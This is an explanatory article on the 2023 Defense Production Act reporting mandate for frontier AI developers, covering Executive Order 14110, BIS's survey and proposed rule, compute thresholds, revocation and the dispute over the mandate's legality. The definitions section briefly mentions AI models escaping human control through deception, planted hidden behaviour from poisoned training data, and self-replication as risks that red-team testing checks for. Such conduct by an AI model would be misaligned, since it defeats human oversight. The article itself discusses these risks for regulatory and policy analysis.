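# The 2023 Defense Production Act Reporting Mandate and the US Government's Power to Compel AI Developers

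## How the US government can compel a private company

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a Korean War-era US statute that lets the president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden relied on it in an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI), which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most capable AI models to report how they trained and protected those models and how the models performed in safety tests. The order used the DPA only to require reporting, but the statute also contains much stronger powers, and it is one of several under which a president might try to control an AI company.

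### Executive orders need a law behind them

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the president's own officials. It has legal force only where the president already has authority to act. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), that authority comes from the Constitution and acts of Congress, and few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Biden's order used a power that Congress had granted long before anyone trained a large AI model, and it gave the government no new power over AI companies.

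The 1952 steel seizure is the standard example of an order issued without such a grant. Facing a strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the majority's. Jackson argued that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authorization, on uncertain ground when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when acting against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because he had not followed the seizure procedures Congress had set, including one in the DPA itself, which at the time let the government requisition property.

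An order has a much stronger legal basis when a statute supports it. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Donald Trump found that meat and poultry met the DPA's test for scarce and critical materials, and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to see that processors kept operating. Although meatpacking is far removed from munitions, Trump, unlike Truman, could point to a delegation of authority from Congress, as Richards notes.

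A later president can revoke even a well-founded executive order, and Congress can cancel its effect by changing the statute it relies on. Companies can also sue. The Supreme Court does not allow direct review of the president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, but judges can set aside what an agency does to carry out the order.

### What a frontier developer does

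A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. In mid-2023 these models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Building one was so expensive that a government that wanted to control frontier AI had to deal with only a handful of companies, most of them American.

A model starts as a huge set of random numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per number in the model for each word-piece of training text, so a model with 100 billion numbers and 2 trillion word-pieces takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is a crude guide to capability, but it is useful to a regulator because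 a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

The training run produces the model weights, which are numbers that fit in a computer file. Anyone with the file can run the model, remove its safeguards or pass it on. Stealing the weights is therefore roughly equivalent to stealing the whole product, and costs a tiny fraction of what the product cost to make.

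Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines red-team testing as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Testers act as adversaries to look for dangerous capabilities. For example, they might try to get step-by-step help with a biological weapon, or see whether the model can break into a computer network. Before a model is released, its developer may be the only party that knows the results.

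### Promises in place of law

In mid-2023 no federal statute specifically regulated frontier models, but on July 21 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to red-team their major new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability and the capacity to copy themselves. They also agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who needed it, watch for insider threats, share information on dangers with governments and each other, and publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do.

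The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they covered no released model on the day of the announcement. The pledges themselves were also unenforceable, as VentureBeat pointed out in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. They did carry some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise may count as deception.

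The companies and the White House both treated the pledges as temporary. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House said in its fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that it was already drafting an executive order and would also seek legislation. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

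Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new agency to license developers, and Senate Majority Leader Charles Schumer held briefings to prepare lawmakers for the subject, but no bill had become law by the time Biden signed the order. In July, the companies had pledged to test their models and protect the weights, whereas the DPA duty was to tell the government about the tests and the protection. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* therefore slightly overstated the connection when it described the order as codifying those pledges.

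### The Defense Production Act in outline

Three titles of the DPA are in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for industries that the president finds essential to national defense. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. Its section 705 lets the government obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This was the main legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements.

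According to Congressional Research Service (2024) testimony to Congress, the original act had four more titles, covering requisition, price and wage controls, labor disputes and credit, and all four lapsed in 1953. Today's DPA therefore contains no general power to take over a company or seize its property. "Nationalizing" an AI developer under the DPA would have to mean something less direct, such as giving the company orders it must fill.

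The statute's remaining powers have grown in other ways. Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", and presidents have made full use of the wider definition, above all under Title III. Since fiscal year 2020 Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October 2026 the Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and it had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, as Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the statute "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". That description is fair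 for subsidies but less useful to an AI company trying to understand compulsion, because a firm under an unwelcome order has a strong reason to ask a judge whether the order serves national defense, and a subsidized firm has no reason to ask the same about its funding.

The DPA is also a temporary law that Congress keeps extending. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and notes a lapse as recently as October and November 2025. Most of the act, including section 705, was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap law moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The act has broad support in Congress, and a bill to extend it to 2031 cleared its House committee in April by 41 votes to 0. Still, a company cannot assume that a given DPA power will be in force next year.

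### The major questions doctrine

Even when the government cites a statute, a court may decide that the statute does not grant the power the government claims. The most important recent limit on such claims is the major questions doctrine. Under it, an agency that claims the power to make a decision of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. A plausible reading of broad or old statutory language is not enough.

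The Supreme Court first used the major questions doctrine by name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's power generation away from coal. On June 30, 2023, three weeks before the companies made their pledges at the White House, the Court used the same reasoning to strike down Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. The administration had relied on a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

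A lawyer for an AI company could have invoked the major questions doctrine against a broad use of the DPA. The act is old and broadly worded, and a president who used it to decide who may train a powerful model would be making a very large decision under language that Congress wrote with other industries in mind. The doctrine's limits were less clear. Judges have traditionally allowed presidents more room in matters of defense. In cases about vaccine mandates for federal contractors, appeals courts also disagreed in 2022 and 2023 over whether the doctrine restrains the president at all or only the agencies. The objection is also weaker against smaller demands, since a duty to file reports is much harder to describe as a decision of vast significance than a licensing system is.

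### How an unused power can work as a signal

A legal power can change what a company does even if no official ever uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company sees a 10 percent chance of a government order that would cost it $1 billion. It then has reason to spend up to $100 million to make the order less likely, for instance by testing its models more carefully, inviting officials in or tightening security. If it puts the chance at one in a thousand, it has reason to spend only up to $1 million, and will probably leave the matter to its lawyers.

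A power works as a threat when a company has good reason to expect both that officials will use it if the company refuses and that they will hold back if it complies. If officials will take control whatever the company does, it gains nothing by cooperating and may do better to resist, hurry or move assets out of reach. Companies usually have to infer this bargain, but officials sometimes state it openly, as the Pentagon did in its February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, the subject of Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

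The July 2023 pledges show how hard it is to detect such an effect from outside. The companies promised to test their models and guard the weights while the White House was openly drafting an order. They may have hoped to shape or soften that order. But they may also have been promising what they meant to do anyway, since they had commercial reasons to protect their weights and several already red-teamed their models.

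Biden's use of the Defense Production Act sent an ambiguous signal. It showed that the White House believed the Act could apply to AI developers, but also that it chose the mildest of the Act's powers to compel them.

Five questions help to judge how credible any such power is: whether the statute clearly covers AI, how fast officials can use it, whether they have used it this way before, whether a court would stop them, and whether the people in office want to use it. These questions apply to each of the legal tools in the following sections.

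Title I covers "materials, services, and facilities." That phrase fairly easily includes chips and data centers, but it is much more debatable whether it includes a file of model weights or a decision not to train a model.

The government can use some of these powers much faster than others. Some bind a company as soon as an official sends a letter. For others, the president must first make a formal finding, or an agency must propose a rule and invite comments. Some Title III spending above $50 million ordinarily needs an act of Congress. Delay gives a company time to lobby, sue or wait for an election.

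Past use of a power shows that officials know how to use it, and can also sway judges. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential power over public land that no statute conferred, partly because presidents had already issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had not objected. But the past use has to resemble the proposed one. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the government used its priority powers during the pandemic to get more masks and ventilators made. That is weak evidence that it would use them to stop a company from making something.

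Court rulings on these powers are hard to predict. The Institute for Law & AI rates how likely the government is to use each power over AI, but it does not estimate any power's chances in a lawsuit because, it says, too much depends on how officials would apply it. A company has to estimate those chances anyway. It also has to ask whether it would really sue a government that buys its products and licenses its exports, and whether a ruling would come in time to matter.

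Whether officials want to use a power is the hardest factor to judge and the quickest to change. A president can decide to use a statute that has sat unused for decades. Even the clearest power goes unused if senior officials are unwilling, but legal doubt may not stop officials who want to act, because an order that a court strikes down after six months still binds the company until then.

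## What the 2023 order required and how it was carried out

Biden's October 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, set out the reporting duty in two subsections. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days, by January 28, 2024, and listed what companies had to report. Section 4.2(b) set the size at which the duty applied to a model or computing cluster. The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and relied on a different statute.

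### Who had to report, and what

A company had to report if it was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. The duty to report computing clusters was wider and applied to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster.

The White House text defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model also qualifies if someone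 could easily modify it to do these things. It still qualifies if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

Nobody can apply that definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet. The order's thresholds in section 4.2(b) avoided this problem by relying on computing power alone until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

A developer had to report on training, weights and tests. For training, it had to describe its current and planned work on such models and the physical and digital security protecting the training process from "sophisticated threats". The concern includes tampering as well as theft, because an intruder who can alter the training data may be able to plant hidden behavior that survives into the finished model.

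The developer had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's servers.

Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team testing based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and what they had done to improve the results or otherwise make the models safer. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

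The requirement for clusters was simpler. The holder had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

### No duty to test or to seek approval

Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-team tests but not to run any. The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that risk to report. The section also set no passing score and gave Commerce no power to delay a training run or a release. If a company's tests showed that its model gave real help to a weapon-maker, section 4.2 required the company to tell the government but did not prevent it from releasing the model.

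Officials and reporters often described a stronger requirement than the one in Section 4.2. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), but Section 4.2 contains no such bar. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that the order required developers to share test results before public release, but the section requires reports "on an ongoing basis" and never mentions release dates. Boak also noted that the companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two developers could have reported results that nobody could compare.

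The government tested some models itself, by agreement with their developers. By October 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, had signed testing agreements with two leading developers and had finished testing one new model before its release, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

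A duty to report can still change how much a company tests, though the direction is unclear. A developer that has to describe its safety tests to the government will not want to report that it ran none, especially if officials can see that its competitors test thoroughly. But a developer that must report any bad results has a reason not to look for them. This second effect was probably weak for the best-known companies, which had publicly promised in July 2023 to test for most of the same dangers. It could have been stronger for a newcomer that had made no such promise.

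### The thresholds and their arithmetic

Until Commerce defined its own conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The example model in the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, would use 1.2% of that. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 1 trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion word-pieces of text.

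For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. These models are usually much smaller than the leading language models, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general one.

The reporting duty covered any computing cluster that had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, sat in a single data center and had internal network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguished clusters built for training from buildings full of unrelated servers, because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results.

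A cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its theoretical peak, would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent utilization, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, the same run would take about 29 days. A leading training chip of 2023, such as Nvidia's H100, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

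Smaller clusters take longer to reach the same totals. The table assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilization.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 83 minutes |
| 25,000 | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.9 days |

A developer with 25,000 chips could thus train a reportable model in under four months without owning a reportable cluster. The government therefore needed reports on planned training, as well as on clusters, to identify everyone who could cross the 10²⁶ threshold. The biological threshold applied to a very different group of developers. A mid-sized company or a well-funded university can afford to run a thousand chips for three days, and many such organizations had never dealt with a national security agency.

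The order left some ambiguity about how to count "integer or floating-point operations" because it didn't specify how precise the numbers must be. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips would make a reportable cluster if 8-bit operations were counted. Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which allowed it to settle such questions and adjust for better hardware.

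### The January 2024 survey

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs industrial surveys as well as export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS gave that date in the Federal Register (2024) more than seven months later.

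Outsiders had trouble following events at the time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said a survey would require companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. This overstated the duty, since most new language models fell far below the threshold. On January 29, Shepardson reported that Commerce would send the requests soon and that companies would have 30 days to respond. But the White House announced the same day, in a statement quoted by Fox News, that the administration had already used the DPA to compel developers to report. The law firm Mayer Brown later concluded, in an article on the legal news site Mondaq, that the White House had apparently meant the survey, but this was only after BIS published its proposed rule in September.

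A survey was the quickest option, because section 705 of the DPA did not require BIS to write a regulation first, and BIS had long surveyed defense industries. Most of its surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending, so asking a software developer whether its product could help someone build a biological weapon was a considerable departure.

Raimondo told Reuters, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me." The remark had no legal force, but Raimondo ran the department that decides on export licenses, so a company might reasonably have worried more about her opinion than about the statutory fine.

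The order had asked for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide. BIS had also chosen who received the survey, so a developer it overlooked had no standing instruction to report. In September, BIS described the January exercise as a "pilot survey" and proposed a permanent system to follow it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

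### The September 2024 proposed rule

BIS announced the proposed rule on September 9, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. Companies would have had to identify themselves by email to BIS, no later than the 15th of January, April, July and October, if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have listed everything planned up to October 15.

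After receiving a notice, BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. BIS could also ask for clarification, which the company would normally have to provide within seven days. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

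The six-month look-ahead would have given the government early warning of most large projects but not all of them. If a company with a suitable cluster decided on April 20 to start a month-long training run on May 1, it would not have reported the run in its April 15 notice, and its next notice would be due on July 15, six weeks after training ended. With another 30 days for answers, BIS might not see the test results until mid-August, though the company could have released the model in June. Such a surprise was unlikely in 2024 because a developer needed many months to obtain the chips and electricity. It would become more likely once a company had the cluster and could start a new run whenever it liked.

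The questions would cover the order's three subjects (training, weights and red-team results) and a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models" or to activities that raised national security concerns. BIS presented all four as requirements of section 4.2(a)(i), but the fourth does not appear there. BIS also wrote in the proposed rule that the questions "may not be limited to" these subjects. It could therefore have asked a developer almost anything about a frontier model without a new presidential order or another rule.

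BIS's proposed rule kept the order's figures of 10²⁶ operations for models and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. It raised the network threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with 200-gigabit links, a common speed. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in one data center. Under the order, a developer could have stayed below the cluster threshold by splitting its chips between two sites, but the proposed rule would have counted both sites as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. BIS planned to cover the biological models in a separate survey.

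Two technical notes partly clarified how companies should count operations. Chip makers often advertise a higher speed for calculations that skip zeros, a technique called sparsity, and BIS told companies to ignore that figure. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Either point could have changed a company's total by a factor of two. The proposed rule did not settle the question of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, however, and it created new uncertainty about whether to add together several training runs on the same model. The order had counted the computing power used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule counted the power used in a "training run". A developer that trained a model in stages might have argued that no single stage crossed the reporting threshold.

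The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It defined companies to include universities and research centers. A foreign developer that trained its models abroad would not have had to report.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It noted that the model threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the duty was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. BIS estimated that reporting would take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time, a small amount of work for a company able to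 buy 100,000 advanced chips.

BIS tied the reports to the DPA by describing them as a continuing study of an industry that national defense depended on. Makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance devices and security software were already adopting AI, so BIS said the government needed to know which models would be available to them, how reliable and secure those models were, and what an adversary could do with similar ones. Critics disputed whether this was enough to make the mandate lawful. The quarterly reporting requirement never became binding during Biden's term. In its summary of the proposal, the law firm Paul, Weiss told clients that the requirements were not yet in effect.

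### Confidentiality and penalties

Companies were handing over information that would be highly valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. BIS explained in the Federal Register that section 705(d) of the DPA bars the government from publishing or disclosing confidential survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. The final decision therefore rests with the president, and a company that objected to disclosure would have had to challenge a national defense judgment.

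The legal protection also did not guard against theft. BIS was proposing to gather every frontier developer's training plans, security arrangements and most worrying test results in one place. It acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

The proposed rule contained no new penalties, because section 705 already had its own. A person who willfully fails to provide required information commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Arnold & Porter (2024), another law firm, warned clients that a company could be prosecuted and ordered to produce the information if it failed to submit its quarterly notice. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the possibility of prison would worry the executive responsible for the report.

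Section 705 also lets the government inspect a company's records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. BIS had proposed only to ask written questions, but if it had suspected that a developer's answers were false, it could have tried to use these stronger powers without a new law.

### Revocation and what became of the reports

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 rescinded orders and memoranda. The opening statement of purpose discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI. Nothing in the document indicates that anyone had considered the reporting duty separately from the rest of Biden's order.

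The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect the reports, but not the legal power to collect them. That power comes from the DPA, and BIS held it through Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that Trump did not revoke. The new order also stated that it did not impair any authority the law grants to an agency. Commerce could have used the same statute to send AI developers another survey the next day. For a company judging the threat of government control, the revocation was much better evidence of the new administration's wishes than of its powers.

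Trump's order directed two senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. By September 2025, BIS had neither issued nor withdrawn the proposed reporting rule, and the department's regulatory agenda listed it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that BIS planned to finish the rule. An agenda entry does not commit an agency to act, and BIS would first have had to revise the draft, which cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority. However, the same agenda explicitly listed the rescission of another Biden-era AI rule, on exports of advanced chips, and did not mark the reporting rule for rescission.

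Little is public about the information BIS collected. The best evidence is an October 2024 statement in which the U.S. Department of Commerce said that companies had reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The department named no companies, gave no totals and described no test results. It also did not say whether any official had acted on a report, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the reports revealed a danger that officials did not already know about.

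Holmes (2024) submitted a Freedom of Information Act request, *AI disclosures*, for the reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had filed one. Holmes sent it to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and its public page shows no released records. The confidentiality rule in section 705(d) would also have applied to a request sent to BIS.

Some in Congress later saw ending the mandate as a mistake. In June 2026, after Trump announced a new policy on frontier models, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Fortune, 2026).

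### State laws that cover similar ground

Two large states have since passed their own reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which settles how to treat training done in stages, a question BIS had left open. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first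 violation, a hundred times the maximum in section 705.

These state laws make public some information the DPA mandate would have kept confidential, such as a company's general approach to testing and security. But neither requires a developer to report where its computing clusters are or to give notice of a planned training run. Under the 2023 order, the federal government could learn about a powerful model before its developer started training it.

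## The dispute over whether the reporting mandate was lawful

The Defense Production Act clearly lets the government demand information from private companies. Critics of the 2023 mandate disputed whether that power extended to AI developers' training plans and safety tests. Even lawyers who thought little of the critics' other arguments had doubts about whether the Act allowed BIS's plan to collect the information every quarter with no end date.

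### What section 705 allows

Section 705(a) applies to "any person", so it can cover a company that has no defense contract. According to the text BIS quoted in the Federal Register, the president may demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the DPA. The reference to discretion helps the mandate's defenders because it means judges should defer considerably to the president, but its critics can point out that the information must still serve the DPA. Officials cannot properly rely on section 705 merely because they are curious about an industry or want evidence for use under some other law.

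Congress added that the power includes collecting information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" in support of national defense. BIS's ordinary surveys easily fit this language. One that ended in February 2022 examined the supply chains of the information and communications technology industry. BIS had also assessed the AI sector before, most recently in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

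Section 705 also directs the president to issue regulations requiring officials to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before starting it, and to check that no other agency already has adequate data. BIS's proposal to ask questions that "may not be limited to" the listed subjects fits poorly with the requirement to define the scope in advance.

The DPA defines "national defense" as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under federal disaster law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The original 1950 definition covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute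 at George Mason University. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The DPA defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would badly damage national security, including the economy and public health or safety. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model by its risk to nearly the same things. But when BIS explained its legal reasoning in September 2024, it quoted only the first sentence of the DPA's definition of national defense, omitted the sentence on critical infrastructure, and based its case on the needs of defense suppliers.

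### How BIS connected AI to national defense

BIS began from the DPA's purpose of keeping American industry able to supply the national defense. Congress had found in the act that the international competitiveness of US industry affects that ability. Defense suppliers were already using AI, and BIS cited, among other examples, a jet drone that the company Shield AI had flown with an AI pilot. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further. Because industries and governments around the world were working to put these models to military use, BIS concluded that American defense suppliers would have to do the same.

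From there BIS derived a need for each kind of information:

- To make sure that defense suppliers could get the models, the government had to know how many companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so. It could then decide whether to stimulate more development.
- An unreliable model inside a piece of military equipment could kill someone, so officials needed to know how developers trained and tested their models.
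- An enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military depended on, so they also needed to know how developers protected it.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to make weapons. BIS wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests so that it could judge whether the defense industry needed new investment, or developers better safeguards, to counter the danger.

The argument is strongest for supply, reliability and security. Any army that buys a critical part wants to know who makes it, whether it works and whether an enemy could tamper with it. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a chatbot can help an amateur grow a pathogen reveals little about whether American industry can equip the armed forces. If every danger that might call for defense spending counts as a question of industrial capacity, very little falls outside section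 705. The sentence that BIS did not quote would have better supported this part of the argument. A model that finds and exploits software flaws could threaten the power grid, which is critical infrastructure, and the disaster law that the DPA incorporates covers man-made hazards as well as natural ones.

BIS also relied heavily on predictions about what larger models could do for defense suppliers because, by the agency's own account, almost no model then in use was large enough to fall under the rule. Those predictions have held up fairly well. By February 2026, the Pentagon cared enough about one frontier developer's models to issue the company an ultimatum.

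### Production and restriction

Republican elected officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the mandate's legality and raised the possibility of a lawsuit, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Institute quotes one objection that the DPA "is about production… not restriction".

Mehra develops this view, reading the DPA's declared policy, structure and history as concerned with getting tangible goods to the people who need them for defense. Dwight Eisenhower used the act to expand mining, Gerald Ford to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Jimmy Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels. Mehra argues that a duty to disclose information about AI models has no connection to that tradition.

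The mandate required reports but did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, so the slogan about restriction misdescribes it. Mehra's point about information is more serious, but it would also count against section 705 itself, which exists to gather information. Congress put that section in a statute about production because officials cannot sensibly direct or fund an industry they know nothing about. Mehra accepts that section 705 is the plausible source of the disclosure requirements. The DPA's history is also less uniform than the argument requires, since Ronald Reagan used the act for work on fiber optics and microelectronics.

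A better question for the critics was why the government wanted the information. Mehra links the reporting duty to some of the order's broadest aims, such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination and the displacement of workers. Those aims come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, and Section 4.2 did not require companies to report on labels, bias or jobs. If BIS had demanded reports for those purposes, it would have had great difficulty tying them to national defense.

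Mehra applies the same strict standard to other presidential actions, and concludes that Trump's 2020 order on meatpacking and Biden's use of the DPA during the 2022 baby formula shortage both exceeded the act. The position is consistent, but a judge who adopted it would have to reject much established practice.

### The lack of an emergency

Critics also argued that AI did not present a national emergency, but Section 705 does not require one. The DPA's declaration of policy, in a passage that Mehra quotes, refers to defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill to renew the act would let the president use Title I's power to prioritize government contracts only in a declared emergency or disaster. That condition would add little if the DPA already applied only in emergencies.

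Mehra makes a subtler argument that the order treated AI partly as a speculative threat, and that the DPA does not support general government planning for crises that have not yet emerged. But the definition of national defense includes preparedness, and an industrial survey is most useful before a crisis. If the government asked who made secure AI models only once the military lacked them, the answers would come too late to do much good.

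### A study with no end date

The indefinite duty to report is harder to defend, because earlier industrial surveys recorded the state of an industry at a particular time. The Institute for Law & AI calls the arguments about production and emergency "legally dubious", but it considers the continuing duty unusual and sees potential executive overreach in such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705. It reached that view before BIS published the proposed rule, when outsiders knew almost nothing about how the reporting worked.

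To support its point about peacetime, the Institute cites a remark by President George H. W. Bush. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own or work in businesses. The Institute acknowledges that the remark has no legal force. It may even help the government, because Bush would have had less reason to complain if he had thought the statute ruled out peacetime data collection. Later administrations did not share his reluctance. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS were planning to survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

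BIS answered the objection briefly, writing that progress in AI required "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". It proposed to put the new duty into its existing regulations on industrial base surveys, so the quarterly reports would legally have counted as surveys.

The statute gives that answer some support. Section 705 mentions regulations, reports and recordkeeping, which suit a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. The pace of the industry also supports it, because information about frontier AI collected in January 2024 was badly out of date a year later.

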